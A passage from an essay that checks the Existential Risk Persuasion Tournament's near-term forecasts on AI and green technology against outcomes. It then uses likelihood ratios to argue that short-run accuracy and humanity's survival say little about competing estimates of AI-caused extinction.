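Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems because the organizers choose the questions in advance and report all the answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its organizers had them predict one another's answers about extinction, and also asked about events only a few years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

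Four of those questions were about AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
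| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The olympiad question has the same bias as the early bets, since it could resolve by 2025 only because an AI won gold. Without it, the superforecasters' average is 12% and the other group's is 30%. Superforecasters had also underestimated AI six years earlier, when Yudkowsky sided with them and lost his bet on AlphaGo.

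Anyone who expected slow progress would get all four questions wrong together, so the evidence from all four is much closer in strength to that from a single question. Each result alone is between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, the four results together would be about 65 times as likely.

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary, shows one reason. The experts expected fast progress in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts better on AI but too optimistic on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million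 tons that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two very simple rules, predicting that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The first rule is close to Caplan's, and it did well here partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Barnett would have avoided his lost bet by following the second rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, which is a good reason not to rely on a single forecaster just for having a good betting record.

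### Does being right about AI make someone right about doom?

The institute also tested whether the tournament's better short-run forecasters tended to share a view of extinction, which would be a reason to trust that view. It found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, but the two groups' accuracy up to 2025 gives little reason to prefer either number.

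The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of doom may still be too low, since they underestimated AI. If it were wrong by the same factor as their average on the AI questions, about 2.5, it would rise to roughly 1%, still well below the experts' estimate. There is no strong reason to expect the same factor to apply, however.

Correct forecasts about AI's abilities don't settle the disagreement about doom because, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 bet, whether superhuman AI arrives and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. If *a* is the chance that it arrives and *d* the chance that it then kills everyone, the chance of doom is *a* × *d*. Suppose a run of impressive results raises everybody's *a* from 10% to 50%. A pessimist whose *d* is 90% goes from a 9% chance of doom to 45%. An optimist whose *d* is 0.1% goes from 0.01% to 0.05%. Both estimates have risen fivefold, but the two still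 disagree about *d* as much as before. So Caplan could accept in 2026 that AI had advanced faster than expected and still scoff at extinction.

Some evidence about abilities bears on *d*. Caplan told The Guardian that he found it bizarre to think that an AI able to improve itself would instantly become infinitely intelligent, since nothing else has ever been infinite. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that an AI pull far ahead of people before they can react. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, Caplan would lose part of his reason for dismissing the danger. Christiano said in 2022 that an olympiad gold would raise his estimate of the chance of such a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But neither the exam bet nor the olympiad tested whether a superhuman AI would want to harm anybody, or whether people could stop it.

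Humanity's survival is also evidence about forecasting skill, though weaker than many people would expect. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of AI doom by 2030 at 30%, another puts it near zero, and humanity reaches 2030. The first forecaster gave this outcome a 70% chance and the second gave it almost 100%. The likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under the first forecast divided by its probability under the second, is about 0.7. To update, a reader multiplies the odds favoring the first forecaster over the second by this ratio.

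| Reader's confidence in the 30% forecast beforehand | Confidence after reaching 2030 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 86% |

Hardly anyone would change sides because of this. If the pessimist gave a 30% chance of doom in each period after that, humanity would have to survive nine periods before a reader who began undecided was less than 5% confident that the pessimist was right.

Humanity's survival is strong evidence only against forecasters who were nearly certain of extinction. The computer science professor gave a 99% chance of extinction within ten years or so. If humanity survives that period, a reader who began equally confident in his forecast and one near zero should end up about 1% confident in his. Colbourn's estimate was about 50% by the start of 2028, and survival until then would lower the same reader's confidence in it from 50% to 33%.

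These bets can only produce evidence against extinction forecasts, because nobody would be alive to update after an extinction. If the world is still here on January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky and Colbourn will both owe Caplan money, adding two wins to his record. Both wins would come from the same event, so a reader should multiply by 0.7 only once.
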